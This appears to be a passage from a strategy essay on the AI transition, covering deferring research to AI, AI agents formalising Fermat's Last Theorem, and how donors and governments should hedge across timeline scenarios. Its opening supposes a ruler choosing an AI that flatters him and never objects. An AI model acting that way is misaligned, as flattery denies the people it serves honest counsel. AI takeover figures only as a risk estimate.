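But security could also remove his reasons to reconsider his values. People often question their values because something has gone wrong, and very little might go wrong for a ruler whose AI solved every practical problem. He might also choose an AI that flattered him and never objected, much as the Pentagon wanted AI that its maker couldn't restrict.

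The order of the ruler's requests could matter a great deal. Suppose that each year he has a 1% chance of asking for a thorough review of his values and a 2% chance of asking the AI to make him permanently certain of them. If whichever request comes first determines the outcome, he has only a one-in-three chance of ever having the review. No ruler has ever been this secure, so both the hopeful and the gloomy predictions are guesses about psychology.

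The ruler might also not need human advisers, since he would probably get most of his advice from AI. Tlaxcala kept its privileges for centuries partly because the Spanish Crown wanted loyal subjects and accepted petitions, but a ruler with loyal AI might not want such subjects or accept their petitions. Someone who wants to affect his later decisions may therefore do better to work now on making AI models honest with the people they serve, or on preventing any one person from gaining that much power, than to try to befriend him.

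## Does research done before the transition become obsolete?

Much of the research done before the transition will probably become obsolete, because AI will be able to do the same work better and faster. Research is most likely to keep its value if it informs a decision that people must make before AI can help, or if later researchers build on it. It may also hold its value better in a fast transition, which leaves AI less time to redo the work before people need the answer.

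### When is an hour of work worth most?

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked how the value of work on preventing human extinction and similar disasters depends on when people do it.

The main reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further off a problem is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer might then learn that another danger mattered more, that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that AI companies would have done the work anyway. All else equal, she would have achieved more by starting later.

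But some kinds of work are worth more if done early. One is course setting, which means finding out that a whole effort is heading in the wrong direction. The sooner people change course, the more of their later work benefits. Another is self-improvement, such as earning a degree or fixing a badly run organisation, which helps in every remaining year. A third is growth, such as raising money or recruiting people who recruit others. Ord thought an hour spent on building a movement early could well produce a hundred hours of work later.

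The last consideration is serial depth. Some research has stages that must be done in order, like the storeys of a skyscraper, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this consideration, because examples from business suggest that a head start of a couple of years is usually enough.

Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. But he was planning for a wait of about 25 to 35 years. AI experts in a survey gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, and the most prominent researchers gave 2050. A movement growing 20% a year becomes about 114 times as large in 26 years, but only 1.7 times as large in three. For someone who expects the transition before 2030, the case for growth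 is therefore much weaker than in 2014. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem, because the danger is closer and easier to see.

### Leaving questions for AI to answer

Ord mentioned in passing that later researchers might have better tools. If those tools include AI that can do research, they could become the most important reason to wait. Some people who study AI strategy, or how humanity should handle the transition, now argue that they should put off every question that can wait. They expect AI, along with growing public interest, to raise the world's capacity for such research to 100 times its present level. They guess this will take about five years, but it could take anywhere from 18 months to 15 years.

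Researchers could then do a year's worth of today's work in under four days. Work done now would matter only if it informed an earlier decision, or if it made the AI-assisted research come sooner or go better. This rule divides most subjects in two:

| Subject | Work on now | Leave for later |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Rules for managing weaker AI systems | A legal system for living alongside superintelligent ones |
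| AI safety | Dangers from AI that is not yet superintelligent | How to align an AI of almost unlimited intelligence |
| Coups | Seizures of power that could happen soon | Defences against coups that only very strong AI would make possible |
| Space | Basic concepts and a rough idea of when the issue will arise | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division |
| AI welfare | Cheap precautions, and which early choices would be hard to undo | Exactly how companies should respond to what AI systems report about themselves |

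Supporters of this approach would still do a quick first analysis of the questions in the last column, in case they have misjudged what can wait. They would also work on basic concepts now, because AI may learn to do research within an existing framework before it can invent a better one. A clearer idea of what counts as a single AI system, for example, could improve a great deal of later work. Working on a question also helps people recognise a good answer to it, just as it is easier to hire someone for a job you know how to do.

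Deciding which questions can wait requires forecasting when people will need the answers. If countries make new agreements on outer space by around 2027, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, at least some questions about space belong in the middle column.

### How large is the discount?

Suppose there is a chance *q* that AI will do 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, leaving a human's paper with 1% of its value. Otherwise AI adds nothing. The paper's expected value is then

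(1 − *q*) + *q*/100

of what it would be without AI. If *q* is 50%, the paper keeps about half its value, and if *q* is 90%, it keeps about 11%.

One critic of the deferral argument uses this arithmetic to show that timing should change priorities without ruling out any subject. The best project on one subject is often more than twice as good as the best project on another, so it may still come first after losing half its value. Suppose also that the value of extra work on a question is inversely proportional to the work already done on it. A funder with 160 researchers and three equally important questions, for which *q* is 0, 50% and 90%, should then assign about 100, 50 and 10 researchers to them, so even the question that AI will very probably answer gets some attention.

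The critic doubts that *q* is above 90% for many questions. AI might become good at engineering long before it is good at philosophy. METR's finding that AI models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments gives this worry some support. An intelligence explosion might happen inside a company that never asks its AI the question, or outsiders might not have access to the best models. People might also need an answer earlier than they expect, because it takes time to persuade others to accept it.

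People who favour deferral accept the arithmetic but think *q* can exceed 90%. Before the Industrial Revolution, for example, someone could have safely predicted that people would think much more about space before anyone went to the Moon. Supporters of deferral also doubt that a simple discount is the right way to treat the remaining cases. If a paper matters only in a world where AI help fails to arrive, its author should write it for that world and ask how much influence she would have there. That world is probably worse than one with AI help, but it's unclear whether her work would matter more or less there. She might do better to help build AI tools for strategy research, which would make such a world less likely.

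For most questions, nobody has good evidence for whether *q* is 50% or 90%, and the choice changes the value of the work almost fivefold. The speed of the transition helps us estimate *q*, which depends on the gap between when AI can do the research and when people need it. Suppose AI becomes an excellent constitutional adviser in 2030, and a government has to decide who may command its robot army. In a slow transition, the decision might come in 2040, after ten years of AI-assisted study, and hardly anyone would consult a paper from 2026. In a fast transition, the decision might come only a few weeks after the AI adviser becomes available, and officials would use whatever research they already had.

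Whether early research stays useful depends partly on how many powers there are. If several face the same decision, the research has several chances to be read. If there is only one, the research is useful only if the few people in charge know about it and trust it.

### Can unfinished research direct AI researchers?

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that it can be worth starting research that people have no hope of finishing in time. Its main example is agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for something to have goals and make decisions. If people can describe the problem clearly and make some progress, they can ask AIs to continue the research. Without this groundwork, people would have to rely more on the AIs' judgement about what to study.

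One commenter objected that someone still has to decide to use the directions. If the leaders of an AI company don't respect a line of research, their AI agents probably won't pursue it, so researchers need to win credibility as well as make progress. Another commenter replied that company leaders matter little, because no company stays far ahead for long and anyone can give a public model a research agenda. A third pointed out that companies have most of the chips and may use them for their own research.

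Anthropic has kept a powerful model for internal use, so outsiders can't assume they will have the best AI. But Anthropic also reports that its researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to produce, in three days, a computer-checked proof that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Outsiders with little money can therefore use AI to do some serious research, at least where a computer can check the results.

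A sceptical commenter thought that short timelines still make long-term theory about ten times less useful. Working on it takes time away from monitoring current AI systems or improving policy. The theory might also be wrong and mislead the AI researchers, and people who have spent years on it have an obvious motive to believe that AI will finish it. The tenfold figure is only a guess, but the danger of bad directions seems real. A capable AI might notice the mistake, but people would then be relying on the AI's judgement, which their directions were supposed to guide.

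Data may be safer to leave behind than theory. Another commenter noted that much research on ageing consists of measuring very slow processes. AI could analyse 20 years of measurements in an afternoon, but it can't go back and collect them.

### Eleven days against five years

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Since 2024 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has led an effort to formalise a proof, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. He received £1 million for the five-year project. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalised a complete proof in 11 days.

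People did very little of the work during those days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, they sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but they wrote no mathematics, and no code beyond the one line that states the theorem. Lean is the programming language that both projects used. But the agents relied heavily on what people had made earlier:

| What people had made | How the agents used it |
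|---|---|
| A 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument | They followed it for the main proof. |
| Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean | They built on its definitions and theorems. |
| The Imperial project's plan | They followed it for the opening steps. |
| Code from the Imperial project and an earlier one | They adapted 106 files. |
| Prove2Me, a platform for joint work on proofs | They used it to divide up and track the work. |

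In *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, Buzzard explains that the agents' main argument works only when the exponent is a prime of at least 17. An earlier human formalisation fills that gap by handling the smaller odd primes.

The Prove2Me platform may have mattered even more. The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, which DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group that helped build it, describes as a unified tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Agents could use the tree to see what still needed proving. The failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the final code, excluding boilerplate.

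This doesn't prove that the agents needed all of it. They wrote about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib contains, so at the same pace they could have written a library of Mathlib's size in about two days. The comparison overstates how easily the agents could have replaced Mathlib, because Mathlib is much better organised and Claude presumably learned to write Lean partly from human code like it. Wiles's proof would probably have been far harder to replace, since mathematicians took more than 350 years to find one.

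The agents also took a different route from Buzzard, who is formalising a more modern proof. His plan helped them with the start of the proof but not with most of the rest. This is good evidence that AI can use an unfinished human project, but it also shows that AI may keep only a small part of it.

### What was left for the human project?

Buzzard had promised to reduce the theorem to results that mathematicians knew in the 1980s, and the agents went further by proving those results too. But he had also promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to create a document that helps people explore the modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic will create such a document.

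Buzzard had already spent a lot of time on work that others could reuse. In the slides *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, he says he spent most of 2025 on a result known since the 1960s. He didn't logically need to prove it, but he wanted some of its main ingredients in Mathlib. This slowed him down on the task that AI was about to finish, but it probably made more of his work worth keeping.

The agents' code is not yet a good substitute for such a library. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of the code with the original papers, and found that some intermediate results apply only to the special curves that appear in this proof. A computer also takes nearly 20 times as long to process the code as it does to process Mathlib. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Mathlib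 doesn't currently accept reviews by AI and already has about 3,000 open submissions. Human reviewers have therefore become scarcer relative to the proofs they need to review.

That advantage for careful human library-building may not last. In November 2026, only two months after the Fermat proof, the company Axiom Math released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry that mathematicians began in 2005. Axiom designed the library for reuse, and *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* says that people and AI agents can import the library's 16 million lines into new proofs. Axiom kept the original's text and organisation, along with its permanent tags, which link each formal statement to the human text.

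### An enormous proof with mistakes in it

In October, Axiom had released an even larger project, a formalisation of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce the formalisation in 43.1 million lines of Lean.

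*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) reports that AI agents followed the first-generation human proof, using an initial plan that people gave them. The agents found many small errors and 34 places where they had to depart significantly from the published record. The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which they used a different route. The project also produced a new theorem. The old articles were therefore still useful even where they were wrong, which suggests that imperfect research can be worth leaving for AI to finish.

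It is also an example of successful deferral. By November 2024 at least one mathematician thought it would be hopeless to get people to formalise such a long proof, and suggested it as a challenge for AI. Anyone who left the work to AI saved years of effort and waited about two years for the result.

Formalising mathematics too quickly could still do harm. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort, but worry about calls to do it all as quickly as possible. They warn that a badly run effort would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage. For example, thousands of later proofs could come to depend on a poorly designed library, which nobody would then want to replace.

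Mathematics is an unusually easy field to hand over to AI, because Lean can check whether each step of a proof is correct. No program can check whether a plan for sharing power between states is wise, so AI may take longer to supersede human research on politics and ethics, and people may find it hard to tell when it has. Errors in that research would also be more dangerous to pass on. Lean would reject any proof by the Axiom agents that relied on a false step, but no similar check would stop an AI adviser from basing a whole constitution on a false claim.

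### Training people and founding institutes

The donor could spend her million dollars on training researchers or founding an institute instead of paying for particular papers. Ord thought general-purpose resources such as money, influence and supporters are less affected by nearsightedness, because people can redirect them when they learn what matters. Trained researchers, unlike finished papers, can change subjects.

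But trainees have to make up for the time spent training them before AI takes over the work. Suppose an experienced researcher gives up a year of her own work to train three people, each of whom then does half as much as she does. If AI takes over in five years, they will have done six researcher-years of work, but if it takes over in 18 months, they will have done only three-quarters of one. They need about 20 months from the start of training to make up for the year she gave up.

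In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), Buzzard writes that denial, anger, bargaining and depression over AI are all well represented among his fellow mathematicians, though he is extremely excited himself. Mathematicians who hoped to be the first to prove important theorems may now have much less chance of doing so, but their training is still useful for understanding mathematics and helping others understand it, and those who wanted to do that have many more theorems to study.

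Training people could even become more valuable for a while if companies need experts to supervise AI agents that do research. One commenter on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* predicts a period when AI agents are very good at doing research but less good at managing it. Companies would then want to hire people to oversee large numbers of agents, and would probably choose those with recognised credentials or good relations with the company. Donors who save money to pay for research by AI agents later would need such people too.

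An institute is likely to be most useful in that period if it already has access to good models, staff who can judge AI's work, and the trust of decision-makers. Acquiring these might take years, even with plenty of AI labour. Founders could wait to see what kind of institute people need if the transition is slow, but in a fast one they would have to begin before they knew. They would then probably do better to hire people who can move between subjects than to build around one research programme.

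## How should one invest without knowing which transition is coming?

An investor should compare her options across every plausible scenario and give more weight to those in which she could change more. Her best option can therefore depend on an unlikely scenario. One person can usually invest for a single scenario if other people invest for the rest, while a foundation can spread its money across several and a government has to prepare for several at once.

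### Why the likeliest scenario can mislead

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord criticizes officials who pick whichever AI forecast they like best. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside her town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't. She should prepare for an eruption even though it is unlikely. Ord's breakdown of one of Kokotajlo's forecasts gives AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the next term, because it is the likeliest, would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

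To compare two investments, the donor can score each one in every scenario and add up the scores. The score is

*P* × *s* × *d*

where *P* is the scenario's probability, *s* is the chance that the investment survives in it, and *d* is the difference a surviving investment makes there.

Suppose she is choosing between a broad index fund and a job that gives her access to the people who run a leading AI company. The table uses invented numbers.

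| | Slow, several powers | Fast, one power | No transformation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100% |
| Chance that the fund survives | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | |
| Chance that her access survives | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | |
| **Fund**, if *d* is always 1 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.18 | **0.51** |
| **Access**, if *d* is always 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.02 | **0.27** |
| **Fund**, if *d* is 5 in the fast case | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.18 | **0.63** |
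| **Access**, if *d* is 5 in the fast case | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.02 | **0.87** |

If a surviving investment does equal good in every scenario, the fund scores higher than access, 0.51 to 0.27. But surviving influence could matter much more where only a few people make decisions. If each unit of influence counts five times as much in the fast case, access scores higher, 0.87 to 0.63.

The two options tie when the factor is three. With a factor of five, access stays ahead as long as it has more than a 34% chance of surviving the fast transition. It also stays ahead if the probability of the fast transition is lowered from the table's value to about 20%, provided the other two scenarios keep their relative odds. The fund's chance of surviving the slow transition, the likeliest scenario, matters little, since even certain survival would raise the fund's total only to 0.83.

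The example also assumes that a surviving fund and a surviving job would do equal good in the same scenario. If the job did twice as much good in every scenario, it would come out ahead, 0.54 to 0.51, without any extra weight on the fast case. The donor probably knows little about any of these inputs, so she should try a range of values and see which ones change the answer.

### Does influence count for more if AI comes soon?

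The factor of five is a claim about leverage, which is how much good an investment would do if a given scenario came true. Some people think leverage is highest if AI arrives very soon, because few others will have had time to prepare and the risk of AI taking over is greater. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill reply that this argument leaves out some large advantages of having more time.

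One analysis compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. A later date would give people who work on AI risk more time to gather money, recruits and knowledge. Effective altruism, a movement that includes many of them, has grown by 10–25% a year, and eight more years at that pace would make it two to six times as large. But governments and other funders would also have more time to act, so each extra person might add less. The movement would probably also have less influence over the leading AI projects, since governments or Chinese companies might control them by then.

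Preventing an AI takeover is also worth more if the world that follows is better. Taylor and MacAskill each roughly estimated the chance that a world without a takeover ends up close to the best possible future. They multiplied the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to enough people with good values, and avoiding serious mistakes in how those people reflect and bargain.

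| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

MacAskill's estimates are far lower than Taylor's, mainly because he sees only a 14–20% chance that enough people with good values have power, while Taylor sees a 55–65% chance. Both still rank 2035 highest. They think a small group is more likely to seize power if AI arrives sooner, and that authoritarian governments will control more of the future if it arrives later. Leaving aside how likely each date is, someone should focus on 2027 over 2035 only if she could reduce the risk of takeover by 29–54% more in the 2027 scenario. But Taylor and MacAskill accept that they could easily have ranked the shortest timeline first if they had made the estimates on a different day.

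The best date to focus on also depends on what someone has to offer. Forethought concludes that researchers and policymakers who already know the field probably have the most leverage if the transition comes soon, because there would be no time to train anyone else. Funders have more leverage if it comes around 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. People trying to make the future go better if no takeover happens may have the most leverage if the transition comes later still, because a takeover is then less likely.

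These estimates make a factor of five look high for many donors. If we use 2027 to represent the fast transition and 2035 the slow one, a donor would have to reduce takeover risk roughly four to five times as much in the fast case as in the slow one to reach even a factor of three, at which access and the fund are equally good. That is plausible for a donor whose advice a company's leaders already trust, but much less so for one who can offer only money. Arrival dates are an imperfect proxy for speed, though Forethought does expect AI that arrives later to improve more slowly.

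### What broad timelines change

Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates, because well-informed experts still disagree so much. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from about three to 100 years.

With a range this wide, slow projects look better than people often assume. Ord thinks a book takes about five years to have an impact, and he sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives before then. Even if AI would make the book worthless, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after allowing for AI. In 2009, he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have since joined, which no two-year project could have achieved.

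Someone with a shorter timeline would have to discount the book much more. Lifland and colleagues' highest estimate is a 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. At that estimate, a five-year book keeps at most 35% of its value. It would still be worth writing if it could do more than about three times as much good as a quick project.

A longer wait also makes it riskier to depend on particular people and companies. By 2035 the United States will have had at least one more president, and other companies may lead the AI industry. Ord therefore recommends being less willing to compromise one's values to please the people now in charge, and less enthusiastic about plans that rely on details of today's world. The donor's job at a leading company relies on such details.

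This advice applies more to the whole group of people trying to improve the transition than to each person in it. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026) summarises Ord's view that someone should be working on each plausible timeframe, but that not every individual needs to hedge. Someone who can achieve something this year should do it, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade shouldn't give that up because AI might arrive first.

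Sharing a portfolio in this way is difficult if nobody knows what is in it. Ord suspects that people who work on AI risk may already be betting on short timelines, but he can't see all of their work. Others think most people should focus on short timelines anyway, since that work would still be fairly useful if AI develops slowly, and they would then have time to change plans. This argument holds for work that people can start late, but not for a movement or research field that needs ten years to grow.

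### Pay off early, survive most scenarios or stay flexible?

The donor could choose investments that produce their benefits before the transition. A campaign that gets hens out of cages next year helps them whatever happens in 2035, so she needn't guess whether its results will last. The best objection is that quick benefits may be tiny compared with lasting ones. If a reform would help the same number of hens every year for 50 years after the transition, a 10% chance of surviving makes it worth five years of benefits on average. She also doesn't know when the transition will begin, and if it is decades away, a rule against slow projects could make her miss a lot of good.

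Another strategy is to choose investments that would last in most scenarios. According to *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), the OECD's scenarios for 2030 range from a plateau in AI to accelerating progress, and current evidence can't rule out any of them. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes a method for such cases, Robust Decision Making, in which planners look for actions that work in many possible futures instead of trying to predict which one is coming.

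However, a robust option may be weak in every scenario. Suppose the donor could pay for training in general research skills, which has a 0.3 chance of surviving in each of the three scenarios. It scores 0.30 if every scenario counts equally and 0.66 if the fast one counts five times as much, coming second both times. It trails the best option by at most 0.21, while the fund and the job can each trail by 0.24. But if she thinks the two weightings are equally likely to be right, the fund and the job each average 0.57 and the training only 0.48.

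Ord thinks it is a mistake to choose the plan that minimises regret over the one with the greatest expected impact. Five years of work can be a good bet even if people can imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made it obsolete. Robust options make more sense for someone who must avoid a very bad outcome.

Finally, the donor could wait to commit her resources. If she could wait until she knew which transition was coming, she would take the job in the fast case and buy the fund otherwise, for a total of 1.23 instead of 0.87. But a company in the middle of a fast transition may have little time for a newcomer. If arriving late cut her chance of access from 50% to less than 26%, she would do better to take the job now.

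*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a similar choice for companies that could adopt AI now, run a small trial or wait. Greater uncertainty makes waiting more valuable. Suppose a system costs $10 million and is equally likely to be worth $8 million or $12 million. A company that commits now breaks even on average, while one that waits and buys only if the value proves to be $12 million gains $1 million on average. If the possible values are $4 million and $16 million, committing still breaks even on average, but waiting gains $3 million. Faster progress can also favour waiting if a system bought now would miss most of the later improvements.

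However, a company that waits learns nothing about how to use the system. In Tewari's model, a trial is better than waiting when the skills it builds are worth more than the trial costs. Similarly, the donor might take a six-month contract at an AI company. She would find out whether she could earn anyone's trust there, and she would still have most of her money.

The comparison with companies has limits. Tewari leaves out competition and assumes that a company sees how good the technology has become before it has to choose. Ord doubts that people will get such a clear signal about the transition. He expects the uncertainty to last until events are under way, when only the crudest responses will be possible.

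### What should a person, a foundation and a government do?

One person can rarely hedge her career across scenarios, because building trust and expertise takes years of full-time work. She should probably prepare for the scenario in which she has most to offer. An experienced policy adviser might concentrate on the next two years and a first-year student on the 2030s, even if they agree about when AI will arrive. She should still hedge her living costs, since other people's successful bets won't pay her rent. A donor, for example, could keep a year or two of expenses in savings and take more risk with the rest of her money.

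A foundation has good reason to split its budget, because the first grants of a given type usually do more good than later ones. Suppose the good each type does is proportional to the square root of the money spent on it, and that the totals of 0.63 for the fund and 0.87 for access assume each gets the whole budget. The foundation would then do the most good by putting about 34% into the fund and 66% into access, for a total of 1.07, compared with 0.87 if it spent everything on access.

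A foundation's best next grant also depends on what other donors support. If they have all bet on short timelines, its next million dollars may do the most good in a ten-year project, even if its staff expect the AI transition sooner. Forethought's examples of work that suits longer timelines include outreach to students, support for candidates for state office, and building up AI safety research in China. Detailed plans for reducing risk with today's techniques suit shorter timelines. MacAskill and his critics separately disagree about how much to save for the transition itself.

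A government is responsible for its citizens in every scenario, so it can't leave the inconvenient scenarios to someone else. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends treating AI forecasts as defence planners treat possible wars. Planners prepare for the serious possibilities without first agreeing on how likely they are. For governments, the report favours investments useful on any timeline, such as technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for talks with other countries.

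Sarma and colleagues also want officials to decide in advance what would make them change their plans. Two such triggers would be AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself and AI that automates more than half of AI research. A two-week project takes about 80 hours. At METR's rate, AI time horizons will grow from 27 hours to 80 in under six months. Governments that review their plans yearly could notice this months too late, so they would need to check much more often.

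Preparing for the worst also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues warn that poorly designed rules could favour large companies over start-ups and discourage useful research, and that nobody can count the inventions that never happen. People can also justify almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe. A government can more easily defend hiring AI testers than imposing early restrictions, because the testers would be useful even if AI progress stalled.

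A powerful government can also change the odds. The donor can treat the 30% chance of a fast transition under one power as fixed, but the US government might raise it by racing for a decisive lead or lower it by slowing AI down. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to estimate how each policy would change the outlook, since officials can learn little about what to do from a probability alone.

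*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the US government focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and on keeping as many long-term options open as possible, rather than try to win the race to advanced AI or slow it. This strategy seems well suited to a slow transition with several powers. If another actor won a fast transition, the government might no longer be free to use the options it had kept.
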